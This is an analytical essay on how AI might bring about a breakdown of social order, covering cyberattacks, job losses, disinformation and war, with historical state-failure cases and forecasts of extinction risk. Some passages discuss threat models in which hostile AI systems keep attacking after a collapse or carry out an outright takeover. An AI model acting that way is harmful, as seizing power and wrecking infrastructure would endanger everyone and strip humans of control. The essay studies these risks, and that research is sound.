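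Attacks involving AI have already disrupted public services. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some of the online services run by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack. For comparison, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, cites the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. None of these incidents came close to bringing down social order.

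AI may also help defenders more than attackers. Barak argues in Windows on Theory that companies neglect security partly because programmers who fix old bugs aren't adding new features. If AI makes programming almost free, companies can afford to do both. A small hospital that can't pay for security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch its network all day. Eventually AI might help programmers prove mathematically that widely used software does what it should. Barak concedes that attackers may adopt the technology sooner.

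This seems right for software that somebody maintains, but a lot of infrastructure runs on old equipment. Haigh advises organisations to take systems offline if they can't scan, update or monitor them properly, which is hard to do with the controls of a working power station. He also wants them to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days. His post, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warns that AI progress changes the risk for all organisations. Defenders could therefore win in the long run but still face a few dangerous years first.

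The damage from a successful attack on one electricity company wouldn't necessarily spread to the rest of the world. Countries have separate grids with different equipment and staff, and unaffected places can send engineers. A worldwide breakdown would require attacks to succeed in many places at about the same time, or to leave so much damage that the places that would have sent help needed it too. Cheap AI attackers make simultaneous attacks more plausible, but AISI's tests don't cover physical damage or repairs.

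### Lost jobs and lost taxes

A state could also fail because it lost too much revenue. Employers might replace workers with AI faster than new jobs appeared. Wages and income tax revenue would fall while more people claimed benefits. The government could borrow until lenders became nervous, but then it would have to cut services or pay its staff late. Unpaid police might stay at home, and people without work or support would have less reason to obey the state.

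Bales adds a political step, drawing on the work of Peter Turchin and of Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Rising inequality makes more people want to join the elite, both to escape relative poverty and to share the elite's power. Many fail, and some try to overthrow the elite with the support of an angry public. The resulting conflict can weaken a government for years.

The employment evidence from 2026 is much milder. In an August update, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did not find widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That gap matters a great deal to people starting their careers, and it might be an early sign of something larger. But it doesn't suggest that a government is about to run out of money, because these workers pay only a small part of any country's taxes,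 and other changes in hiring may explain some of the gap.

The losses might also stay limited for economic reasons. As Bales explains, AI can raise productivity and so increase demand for the tasks that people still do, and it can create new tasks, as computers created the need for IT support. If those effects are large enough, demand for labour won't fall permanently. Unemployment could still rise for several years while people learn new skills, which might be enough to cause a crisis in a state that is already weak.

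Barak thinks any massive economic effect of AI would come with massive growth, which could pay for a much larger safety net while still reducing the national deficit. An invented economy shows when that would work. It produces 1,000 a year, of which 600 goes to wages, taxed at 30%, and 400 to profits, taxed at 15%:

0.30 × 600 + 0.15 × 400 = 240

AI then cuts wages by 25%, to 450, and raises total output by 20%, to 1,200, so profits rise to 750:

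0.30 × 450 + 0.15 × 750 = 247.5

Revenue has gone up slightly, but workers have lost 150 in pay. The government could replace all the lost pay by raising the tax on profits from 15% to 34%, and owners would still keep more after tax than before. This country has enough money to compensate its workers, so the difficulty is getting owners to pay the higher tax.

Now suppose that the extra profits go to AI companies abroad. Profits at home stay at 400, and revenue falls to

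0.30 × 450 + 0.15 × 400 = 195

which is a drop of 19% just as more people need support. The growth objection is therefore strongest for countries that can tax the companies that benefit. Bales notes that a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China, develop most advanced AI models, while many developing countries rely heavily on demand for their labour. If lost revenue did bring down a government, it would more likely be in one of those countries than in the countries that build the AI.

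### Information that nobody trusts

AI can produce false news cheaply and send messages that imitate someone the recipient trusts, such as an employer, a relative or a government minister. Some people will then believe false claims, and others will stop trusting true reports as well. In an emergency, that distrust could be more dangerous than the false beliefs. If a water company tells a town to boil its water and half the residents think the message is fake, many of them will fall ill and fill the hospitals.

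In early 2025, Bales judged AI-written text to be roughly as persuasive as human writing, and thought it plausible that disinformation campaigns had not affected elections much so far. The judgement about persuasion is already out of date. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

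Persuading someone to donate is a much smaller effect than destroying a country's shared sense of what is true. Officials could use the same abilities to explain a real emergency, and AI can help detect disinformation as well as write it. Societies have also kept order through long periods when many people distrusted the government and the newspapers. On its own, this is probably the weakest of the four routes to a breakdown, but it matters more during a cyberattack, an economic crisis or a war, because it could slow the response.

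### War

AI could make war more likely by changing what governments expect. A country may prefer to fight now if it thinks its rival is about to gain an unbeatable military lead, or if it believes it has such a lead but will soon lose it. Barak also worries that nuclear powers will fear losing their edge and be tempted to use their weapons before AI makes defences too good.

Bales describes a less deliberate way this could happen, in which governments and companies hand decisions to AI systems that pursue each group's narrow interests. The competition could then become so intense that it causes wars that leave even the winners worse off.

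War would damage order more directly than lost revenue or disinformation. It destroys power stations, ports and bridges, and it diverts money and repair crews to the fighting. It also reduces help from abroad, because countries that might have sent engineers are either enemies or busy defending themselves.

The evidence for this route is mainly history and reasoning about incentives, since nobody can run AISI's kind of test on a war. Incentives can also discourage a first strike, which makes sense only if the attacker expects to escape serious retaliation. Against a nuclear power, that means finding and destroying nearly all its weapons. Even a large lead in AI might not make a government confident enough to try, but leaders who don't understand the new systems might be more confident than they should be.

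### When shocks add up

Rich countries with working institutions would probably survive most single shocks, but Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that a series of them could still end in collapse. She calls a catastrophe *accumulative* when many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse", and *decisive* when it is abrupt and has a single cause, such as a superintelligence that seizes control.

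Different AI systems first cause separate local problems, such as disinformation in one country and job losses in another. Because economies, governments and armed forces depend on each other, a problem in one affects the others. These effects then make the original problems worse. For example, a government that responds to unrest with more surveillance may provoke more resistance, which it meets with still more surveillance. Past some threshold, society can no longer correct itself, and a small further shock changes it completely.

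Her thought experiment is set in 2040. People can't tell real recordings from fakes, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, and mutual distrust hinders repairs. Errors in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

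The trigger is a weakness in this scenario. On Kasirzadeh's account, a modest disturbance should be enough to cause collapse by then, but an attack that leaves billions of people without power would be a global catastrophe even for a healthy society. So the scenario doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from the accumulated damage. A job loss of 40% is also far beyond anything in the 2026 data, although she offers it as part of an illustration, not a prediction.

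Bales calls his related model a polycrisis. In Bales's model, AI will cause several kinds of harm that make each other worse, and the combined result could be an existential catastrophe. He is most helpful on how the harms might interact, and describes four ways they could reduce a society's ability to deal with the next problem.

- Unemployment and inequality could weaken the social contract, so that the state has less support and more unrest to deal with.
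- Responding to attacks and accidents uses up money, staff and patience. At its worst, Covid left Britain's hospitals with little spare capacity, and repeated disasters can make people give up.
- Rich people can shield themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act may notice the harm last.
- Disinformation and rapid change make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

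Bales deliberately leaves out most of the ways things could go well, and claims only that the danger is plausible enough to study. He acknowledges, for instance, that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. His model ends in extreme concentration of power, a loss of human control as AI systems take over more decisions, or an outright AI takeover, but not in the broken world. He suggests that a weakened state could be an easy target for an authoritarian coup, so a breakdown of order might lead to the ruled world.

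A small calculation with invented numbers shows how shocks that a society could survive one at a time might overwhelm it together. Suppose that a region's crews can complete 100 units of repair work a week. Whatever they leave undone grows by 25% before the next week, because food spoils, pipes burst and thieves strip empty buildings. If *B* is the backlog and *R* is the weekly repair capacity, then

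next week's *B* = 1.25 × (*B* − *R*)

With *R* at 100, a backlog of exactly 500 stays the same, since 1.25 × 400 = 500. The crews will eventually clear a smaller backlog, but a larger one will keep growing.

| What happens | Backlog at the start | Backlog four weeks later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shock of 300 | 300 | 12 | Repaired in the fifth week |
| Two shocks of 300 at once | 600 | 744 | Keeps growing |
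| The same two shocks, two weeks apart | 488 when the second hits | 469 | Slowly repaired |
| One shock of 300, but only half the crews are working | 300 | 372 | Keeps growing |
| Two shocks at once, with neighbours doubling the crews | 600 | 23 | Repaired in the fifth week |

The row with half the crews is a small example of the accumulative hypothesis. The region once repaired the damage from the same shock in five weeks, but lost wages or broken trust have since kept half its crews at home. Timing also matters, as a gap of two weeks between the shocks is just enough to save the region. Failures might well coincide if many institutions use the same AI models or data centres, a shared dependence that Sienicki and Sienicki say could correlate otherwise separate failures.

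The row with help from neighbours supports the objection that local failures need not spread. In this model, neighbours can still rescue the region by doubling the crews if they start by the end of the seventh week. A week later, the backlog would be too large even with their help. Neighbours are less likely to help if they have been hit too, so the number of places affected at once matters a great deal.

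Real damage does not grow by a fixed percentage forever, because people ration what they have, abandon what they can't repair and find substitutes. At most, the example describes how order could break down in a region. It can't show that the breakdown would be permanent, because that depends on how the survivors behave and whether they can rebuild.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can quickly become global, and she gives Covid as an example. Interconnection is a good reason to expect problems to spread, but a much weaker reason to expect them to last. Covid disrupted trade around the world, yet governments kept functioning, and the same connections helped to spread vaccines.

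Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as an advantage, because it gives researchers a reason to monitor many systems and look for early warnings. That is reasonable advice, but the hypothesis is hard to test for now. She doesn't say how much accumulated harm would be too much, and suggests computer simulations as a next step.

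### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak reaches a similar conclusion less formally. He guesses that if the arrival of very advanced AI goes badly, the most likely reason will be a "hot mess", a combination of problems with no single cause. He compares this to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved intended.

In his example, people blame AI, fairly or not, for large job losses. Public anger slows data centre construction, so computing power becomes scarce and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but far from catastrophic. The American government panics and restricts all new models to AI companies' own researchers and the security services. Rumours spread about what the secret systems can do. China stops releasing its models openly and begins its own secret programme. Eventually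 one side believes that its AI and robots have given it a large but temporary advantage, and is tempted to strike first.

Several steps that make things worse are reactions to earlier harm. The anger over jobs slows construction, and the restrictions that follow the terrorist attack create the secrecy that frightens China. A government that restricted AI to prevent another attack could therefore increase the risk of war, although doing nothing about the attack would have drawbacks too. Barak worries that countries might panic and swing in both directions, holding back AI in medicine or self-driving cars while rushing it into autonomous weapons.

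Barak's guess that a hot mess is the most likely bad outcome is less informative than it sounds, because he defines the category to include almost any combination of the other problems. His comparison of the secret race to the race to build the hydrogen bomb also partly undercuts his scenario, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union struck first. The story stops before the strike, which could lead to a short war, a victor who rules everyone else, or a breakdown of order in both countries. Barak thinks things will more likely than not go well, but he expects this kind of disaster to become much more likely if most people suffer the short-term pain while a small group enjoys the gains.

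## Would a breakdown of order mean lasting lawlessness?

Many people expect that if governments fail everywhere, armed gangs will kill one another for supplies, as they do for petrol in the *Mad Max* films. They are predicting both that people will turn on each other once nobody enforces the rules and that the fighting will then go on for years. How long the lawlessness lasts matters even more than how violent it is at the start, because it affects whether survivors eventually rebuild. If they do, the breakdown is a global catastrophe, and if they never do, it is an unrecoverable collapse.

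Nobody has seen order break down worldwide. The closest evidence comes from natural disasters, which are short, and from states that failed while the rest of the world kept functioning.

### What people do after a hurricane

*Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) traces disaster research to the late 1940s and early 1950s, when American government agencies wanted to know whether society would break down after a nuclear attack and paid social scientists to study disasters. The researchers found that survivors mostly helped one another, did much of the search and rescue themselves, and put old quarrels aside for a while.

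Quarantelli (1994), in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*, summarises research since the Second World War. Looting is rare in a typical disaster, and often there is none. Overall, reported crime and arrests usually fall below their everyday levels, and surveys of residents don't show a jump in victims either. Yet 70 to 90% of people in the area hear stories of looting. His later paper, *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities*, covers six common beliefs about disasters for which early field studies found little or no support. One is that people with important jobs abandon them, which would matter a great deal to a city that needed its repair crews.

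This is decent evidence, because interviews, police records and surveys over several decades show the same thing. But Quarantelli limits the finding to the emergency period in "Western type societies", by which he means rich, industrial ones.

Tierney and her co-authors also examined two weeks of coverage in three newspapers of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005. The papers described a city in the hands of armed gangs. Journalists also passed on rumours of multiple murders and child rape in the stadium where people were sheltering, but these rumours later proved groundless. A study of newspapers can't establish how much looting there was, and Tierney and her co-authors say that nobody had solid data on it. They do show that believing in lawlessness can be dangerous. Within three days of the hurricane, the state's governor and the city's mayor had ordered police to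 pursue lawbreakers instead of concentrating on saving lives.

A rare exception occurred after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, when large groups of people looted on the Caribbean island of St. Croix, though not in the other places the storm hit hard. Quarantelli went to St. Croix to find out why. The hurricane had destroyed most of the buildings there, the government and police had almost stopped functioning, and nobody knew when help would come. Crime and resentment between rich and poor had also been high before the storm. This exception matters despite its rarity because a worldwide breakdown would reproduce most of these conditions in a great many places.

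Ordinary disasters differ from a lasting collapse because help comes from outside and survivors usually expect the police and courts to be back within weeks. After Katrina, the United States sent more than 72,000 troops, and food and money arrived from places the storm had missed. A thief who expects order to return risks both prison and the contempt of the neighbours. Someone who shares bottled water for three days might not share seed grain in a second hungry winter, and we can't learn from hurricane studies whether they would.

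A long emergency would also give people reasons to cooperate. Neighbours who must farm the same valley for years can punish cheats by refusing to deal with them again, and they need each other to guard the crops at night. Failed states are a better guide to how these pressures balance, because some have lasted for decades.

### Albania, 1997

Albania's government lost control after pyramid schemes collapsed. The schemes, which paid early investors with money from later ones, owed the equivalent of almost half of the country's GDP, and about two-thirds of the population had invested in them, according to the IMF (2000). Protesters blamed the government, which was already corrupt and repressive and had tolerated the schemes.

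For a few weeks in 1997, Albania was largely lawless. *Albania's Transformation since 1997* (Jusufi, 2017) recounts that people looted the army's weapons stores until almost every family had a gun. The police were largely inactive. Armed bands held up buses and blocked roads, blood feuds revived, and people traded guns for wheat. Most citizens stayed indoors, terrified. About 2,000 of the country's roughly three million people died.

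Rebel committees took over many southern towns. Human Rights Watch (1998) reports that some were local attempts to restore order, while gangsters ran others. On 9 March the president agreed to a government of all the parties. A multinational force led by Italy landed in April, and the opposition won elections on 28 June. The Carter School's *Ending The Armed Conflict In Albania* credits the force with ending the conflict. That may overstate its role, since the political deal came a month before it landed. Human Rights Watch adds that most observers thought its real purpose was to keep refugees out of Italy, although it did help to stabilise the country. Jusufi concludes that Albania overcame the disorder within a year or two.

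### Iraq after 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq brought down the state. By the time the American administrator Paul Bremer arrived that May, most officials had left their offices and looters had stripped public buildings bare, according to RAND's history *Occupying Iraq* (2009). The army and much of the police force had deserted. Bremer then dismissed about 30,000 senior members of the former ruling party from public jobs and formally disbanded the army. His predecessor, Jay Garner, had advised him against both decisions.

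The United States Institute of Peace drew on interviews with 113 American officials, soldiers and contractors who had served in Iraq. It concluded that unchecked looting creates a climate of impunity that encourages violent crime, and that training a police force takes at least five years even in the best conditions. The interviews leave out Iraqis, who might have remembered events differently, but other accounts also describe the early disorder worsening. An insurgency began within months, and a sectarian civil war followed.

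Scholars still dispute how much of this was avoidable. Byman (2008), in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, examines whether an insurgency was inevitable and finds that American mistakes, including using too few troops and disbanding the army, made the underlying problems much worse. So outside intervention doesn't always shorten a breakdown. In Albania, outsiders supported a deal that the country's own parties had made, whereas the occupiers of Iraq dismantled what was left of the state and then had to build another.

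Iraq had elected governments for most of the following years, but they did not always control the country. The extremist group ISIS captured a large part of it in 2014. According to USIP, Iraq declared victory over the group in December 2017, more than fourteen years after the invasion. About five million of the six million people displaced by the war with ISIS have since gone home.

### Somalia after 1991

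Somalia is the longest-lasting of these cases. Clan militias overthrew the dictator Siad Barre in January 1991, then fought each other over what he left behind. *Better off stateless* (Leeson, 2007) cites an estimate that war and drought killed 300,000 people in the following year. *Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project* (Menkhaus, 2018) reports that a million refugees fled during the civil war of 1988 to 1992. A United Nations mission failed to restore a government.

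The fighting then died down, although nobody had won. From 1995 to 2006 Somalia had what Menkhaus calls "not war not peace", with sporadic clashes and constant insecurity. Clan elders settled disputes under customary law, and businesses hired guards. *State Failure, State-Building, and Prospects for a “Functional Failed State” in Somalia* reports that some municipalities provided basic security and services while outsiders' attempts to revive the central government kept failing. By the early 2000s, war caused about 4% of Somali deaths, roughly the same share as childbirth.

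Rebuilding a state in Somalia was much harder than reducing the violence. A transitional government formed in 2004. Just before its successor took office in 2012, Menkhaus (2012) predicted in *Somalia's 20-Year Experiment in Hybrid Governance* that the new government would probably control no more than much of the capital. In 2018, 27 years after the collapse, the government still relied on 22,000 African Union troops to protect it from the jihadist group Al-Shabaab. Menkhaus thinks that many of the politicians responsible for building the state preferred it weak, because a weak state attracted foreign aid and couldn't tax or police them.

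| | Albania | Iraq | Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Savings schemes, then the police and army | The whole state, after an invasion | A dictatorship, after a civil war |
| Violence | Looting, armed bands, about 2,000 deaths | Looting, insurgency, civil war, ISIS | Clan war and famine with about 300,000 deaths in a year, later Al-Shabaab |
| Who restored rules | Political parties, some local committees, foreign troops | New Iraqi governments and foreign forces | Elders, towns and businesses, then a weak government with foreign troops |
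| How long it took | Less than a year or two | Over 14 years to the defeat of ISIS | Local order within several years; national order still incomplete after 27 |

### From robbers to rulers

In all three countries, most people spent very little time fighting over scraps. The violence either subsided or became organised, with armies, militias and insurgents that had leaders, territory and income. Organised groups can kill far more people than a gang of looters can, so the *Mad Max* picture may even understate how deadly a breakdown could be, but these groups also tend to impose rules.

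*Governance without Government in Somalia* (Menkhaus, 2006) describes a shift "from warlord to landlord," in which people who have acquired property start to want security for it. The economist Mancur Olson gave a general reason for this in 1993. A bandit passing through does best by taking everything, while one who expects to stay does better by taking a share each year and keeping rival bandits away.

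Suppose a village's harvest and seed grain are worth 100. A band can take all of it once, after which the village produces nothing, or it can take 40 every year. If *p* is the chance that a band in control this year will still be in control next year, the yearly share is worth

40 ÷ (1 − *p*)

on average over the band's whole stay. At *p* = 0.6 this comes to exactly 100, so the two plans pay equally well. At *p* = 0.9 it comes to 400, and the band has a strong reason to protect the village. At *p* = 0.3 it is only 57, and the band will take everything now.

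Pillage therefore lasts longest where several groups are evenly matched and none expects to keep its territory. Once a group feels secure, lawlessness usually gives way to rule by whoever has the guns, which is undemocratic and may be brutal. The survivors in the broken world who pay local armed men for protection already live partly under this kind of rule.

### Was Somalia better off without a government?

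Leeson makes a stronger claim, that Somalis were better off under anarchy than under Barre. He compared every development measure for which he could find figures both from the last years of the dictatorship and from 2000 to 2005. Of the 18 measures, 14 improved, two got worse, one stayed the same, and income was unclear. These are some of them:

| Measure | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 46 years | 48.5 years |
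| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 13% | 7.5% |

He thinks this is because Barre's government did more harm than good. It seized land, censored everything and spent 90% of its regular budget on the military and administration. Trade grew after it fell, and cattle exports to Kenya more than doubled between 1991 and 2000.

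The comparison leaves out the worst years, 1991 and 1992, as Leeson acknowledges, so it omits the deaths during the collapse. It also stops just before heavy fighting resumed in 2006. The figures are unreliable too. *Somalia after state collapse*, which also describes how Somalis managed without a state, advises treating all such data with "extreme caution". Leeson reports, for example, that the share of babies who were underweight fell from 16% to 0.3%. The second figure is far below the rate in any rich country and is almost certainly a mistake in the data.

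Other causes could explain part of the improvement. Somalis abroad sent home large sums, and foreigners sent aid. The national averages also include Somaliland and Puntland, two northern regions that had simple governments of their own. Leeson replies that the money from abroad grew partly because the collapse ended Barre's ban on an informal system for sending it. He also finds that Somalia improved more than its neighbours on most measures. But Ethiopia, which had a government, did better on life expectancy, infant mortality and sanitation.

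The evidence supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that losing an exceptionally predatory government may not leave people worse off ten years later if they can still trade with the rest of the world. It offers little reassurance about losing governments that run hospitals and power grids. In a global collapse, there would also be no Kenyan buyers and no relatives with jobs in Europe to send money home.

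### Would civilisation recover from a global collapse?

The most detailed optimistic argument, a 2020 post by Luisa Rodriguez on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about survival. Rodriguez considered catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, and thinks it unlikely that any of them would lead directly to extinction. The survivors would live in many separate places, so a single famine or war would be unlikely to reach them all. Food, fuel, tools and seeds left by the dead would give them time to learn to farm, and they would still have books and people with useful skills.

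How long inherited supplies would last depends heavily on how many people die and how quickly. If the world's stores held enough food to feed everyone for three months, and a disaster suddenly killed 90% of people but left the stores intact, the survivors would have enough for 30 months. If it killed 5%, they would have enough for little more than three. The broken world is closer to the second case, since hundreds of millions have died out of more than eight billion. Farms would still produce some food without fuel and fertiliser, but possibly not enough, and the famine could kill many more people than the breakdown did. Humanity would almost certainly survive, but possibly with far fewer people than the billions who lived through the breakdown.

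Surviving is also easier than rebuilding. Haydn Belfield's 2023 chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* reviews how a collapse might become an existential catastrophe, either because the survivors die out or because they live on but never recover. Rodriguez's argument is much stronger against extinction than against permanent stagnation.

There are also good reasons to expect survivors to rebuild. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so it doesn't seem to need much luck. The case for industry is weaker, because the Industrial Revolution began only once, and survivors would have less coal and oil within easy reach than eighteenth-century Britain had. But they would know that industry was possible. They could salvage enormous amounts of refined metal from ruined cities, and learn from dams and wind turbines how to do without coal. The main risk is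 delay, because the last people who had run a power station would die within about sixty years, and after that their successors would have to learn from manuals.

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, is more pessimistic about a modern collapse than about earlier ones. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) surveys collapses over several thousand years. He uses "Goliath" for a society in which a few people dominate the rest through violence and control of resources. When a Goliath fell, he argues, ordinary people often did quite well, and skeletons suggest that people grew taller after Roman rule ended. This argument resembles Leeson's account of Somalia and has a similar weakness. If a collapse kills many people, the survivors have more land each and may eat better, so their gains don't show that the collapse was good for the population as a whole.

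Kemp gives three reasons why a collapse would be worse now. Some rulers fighting to keep power would have nuclear weapons rather than swords or muskets. Most people could once go back to farming or foraging, but most of us now have specialised jobs and depend on supplies from around the world. The threats, such as climate change and engineered diseases, are also larger than those that brought down earlier societies.

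These are good reasons to expect a much higher death toll and a slower recovery, but they do not show that recovery would never come. Nuclear weapons and dependence on distant suppliers would make a collapse more severe, though neither would obviously stop people from rebuilding a century later. Past recoveries are only limited evidence that society would recover, because when one society fell, there were nearly always others nearby from which people could relearn what they had lost.

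### What AI would change

AI systems that survived a collapse could help people rebuild. An open-weight model running on a solar-powered laptop could tell people without a doctor or engineer how to treat cholera or repair a water pump. It would sometimes be wrong, and a village without experts might not notice a mistaken dose until somebody died. The computers would also wear out, and making new chips requires factories and suppliers in many countries, so survivors would do well to print out what they learned. AI would probably be most useful in the first decade or two, when experienced engineers were still alive to check its advice.

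Hostile AI systems would face the same shortages. The agents that attacked real organisations in 2026 ran in data centres that people powered and maintained, and a long blackout would have stopped them. To keep attacking after a collapse, AI systems would need their own supply of electricity and spare parts. If they could run power stations and chip factories while wrecking everyone else's, they would be in control, and the collapse would have become an AI takeover.

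A less capable hazard might still return from time to time. Malicious software could lie dormant in old equipment, for example, and spread again whenever people reconnected it. Suppose that rebuilding takes ten years without an attack, that any attack destroys all the progress so far, and that the chance of an attack is the same every year. The average time until people succeed is then

(*q*^−10 − 1) ÷ (1 − *q*)

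where *q* is the chance of getting through a year without an attack.

| Chance of an attack each year | Average time to rebuild |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13 years |
| 30% | 115 years |
| 50% | about 2,050 years |

Bostrom asks why people would fail to rebuild. A recurring hazard could explain it, but only if it struck very often and people never learned to defend themselves. Most survivors would learn to, and their defenses could include keeping machines off networks, using equipment without computers, or rebuilding in several places at once.

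After a collapse, AI seems more likely to do permanent harm by helping one warlord take control than by prolonging the lawlessness. For decades, none of Somalia's armed groups conquered the rest, partly because each leader depended on fighters from his own clan. A warlord with a working stock of autonomous drones would need fewer loyal fighters and could hold more territory. Kemp argues that weapons a few people can monopolise help Goliaths to form, and these drones would fit that description for as long as their owner could repair and power them.

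In the village example, the drones would raise *p*, the warlord's chance of still being in charge next year, so the pillage would stop sooner. Many hungry people might welcome the change. Rivals have often limited what a warlord could do, and people could sometimes escape to a rival's territory. But if a single group controlled the only working AI weapons and used them to restart the power stations and chip factories, it could turn the broken world into the ruled world, with order restored over a wide area and nobody able to remove the group.

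## How likely are these outcomes compared with extinction?

Forecasters disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Most of those who estimate the risk of extinction separately think a catastrophe would be more likely to leave survivors than to kill everyone, though MIRI is the main exception. But the most quoted figures come from questions that combine the two outcomes, so they don't show how much of the risk is extinction.

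### Surveys that combine extinction with survival

The best-known estimates come from a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The survey's general question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered this question. Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because some gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

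The other respondents were asked either about the next hundred years or about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median for each version was 5% or 10%. The loss-of-control version had the 10% median, although it covers only some of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so its median should have been no higher than the general question's. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but wording alone seems able to move the median from 5% to 10%.

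AI Impacts collected answers for its newest survey round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median doubled in a year, while the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share change their answers.

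In the same round, around 70% of researchers thought that authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% thought the same about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. This suggests that more of them were worried about something like the ruled world than about the managed world. But they were rating concern rather than likelihood, and a regime that controls its own population for a decade falls far short of a permanent world dictatorship.

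In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to share their answers publicly. The median of these answers was 25% and the mean was 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%.

The organisers did not ask about extinction separately, so the only breakdown is in the comments. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even now. These respondents could expect the same future and still report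 very different probabilities.

Some researchers estimate the chance of extinction alone. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting it above 10% within the next decade. In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recruited the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample. All three estimates are at least as high as the AI Impacts median for extinction and disempowerment combined, so we can't subtract one person's extinction figure from a survey's combined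 figure to get the chance that people survive but are disempowered.

Language models have also begun to give the combined figure. In November 2026, Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 of them. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Their answers are therefore very weak evidence that 10% is right.

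### Forecasts that separate the outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has asked more specific questions. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events over a few months or years). They separately forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period and the chance that it would cause extinction, defined as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people.

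| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The top row includes extinctions, so dividing the bottom row by the top gives a rough estimate of the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction. This share is about a quarter for the experts and about a fifth for the superforecasters. It is only rough because it divides one median by another. The groups disagreed far more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about how likely a catastrophe would be to kill everyone.

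In April and May 2023, FRI tried to find out why people disagreed so much. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, debated and looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10%, and the worried group's was 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

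FRI defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that world output stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Annual output is now more than $100 trillion, so the output threshold requires losing about 99% of the economy. The definition includes the worst versions of the broken world but excludes any dystopia that is rich and populous. A sceptic could therefore answer 0.12% and, without contradiction, think it quite likely that AI systems or a dictator will rule the world in 2100.

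FRI also asked both groups for the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The sceptics' median was 30%, 250 times their figure for existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group's was 40%. FRI had both lengthened the period and added harms, so it's unclear how much each change raised the sceptics' estimate.

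Timing explains much of the disagreement. Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But FRI also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics also doubted that even advanced AI could easily kill every human, and some expected society to respond better to the danger.

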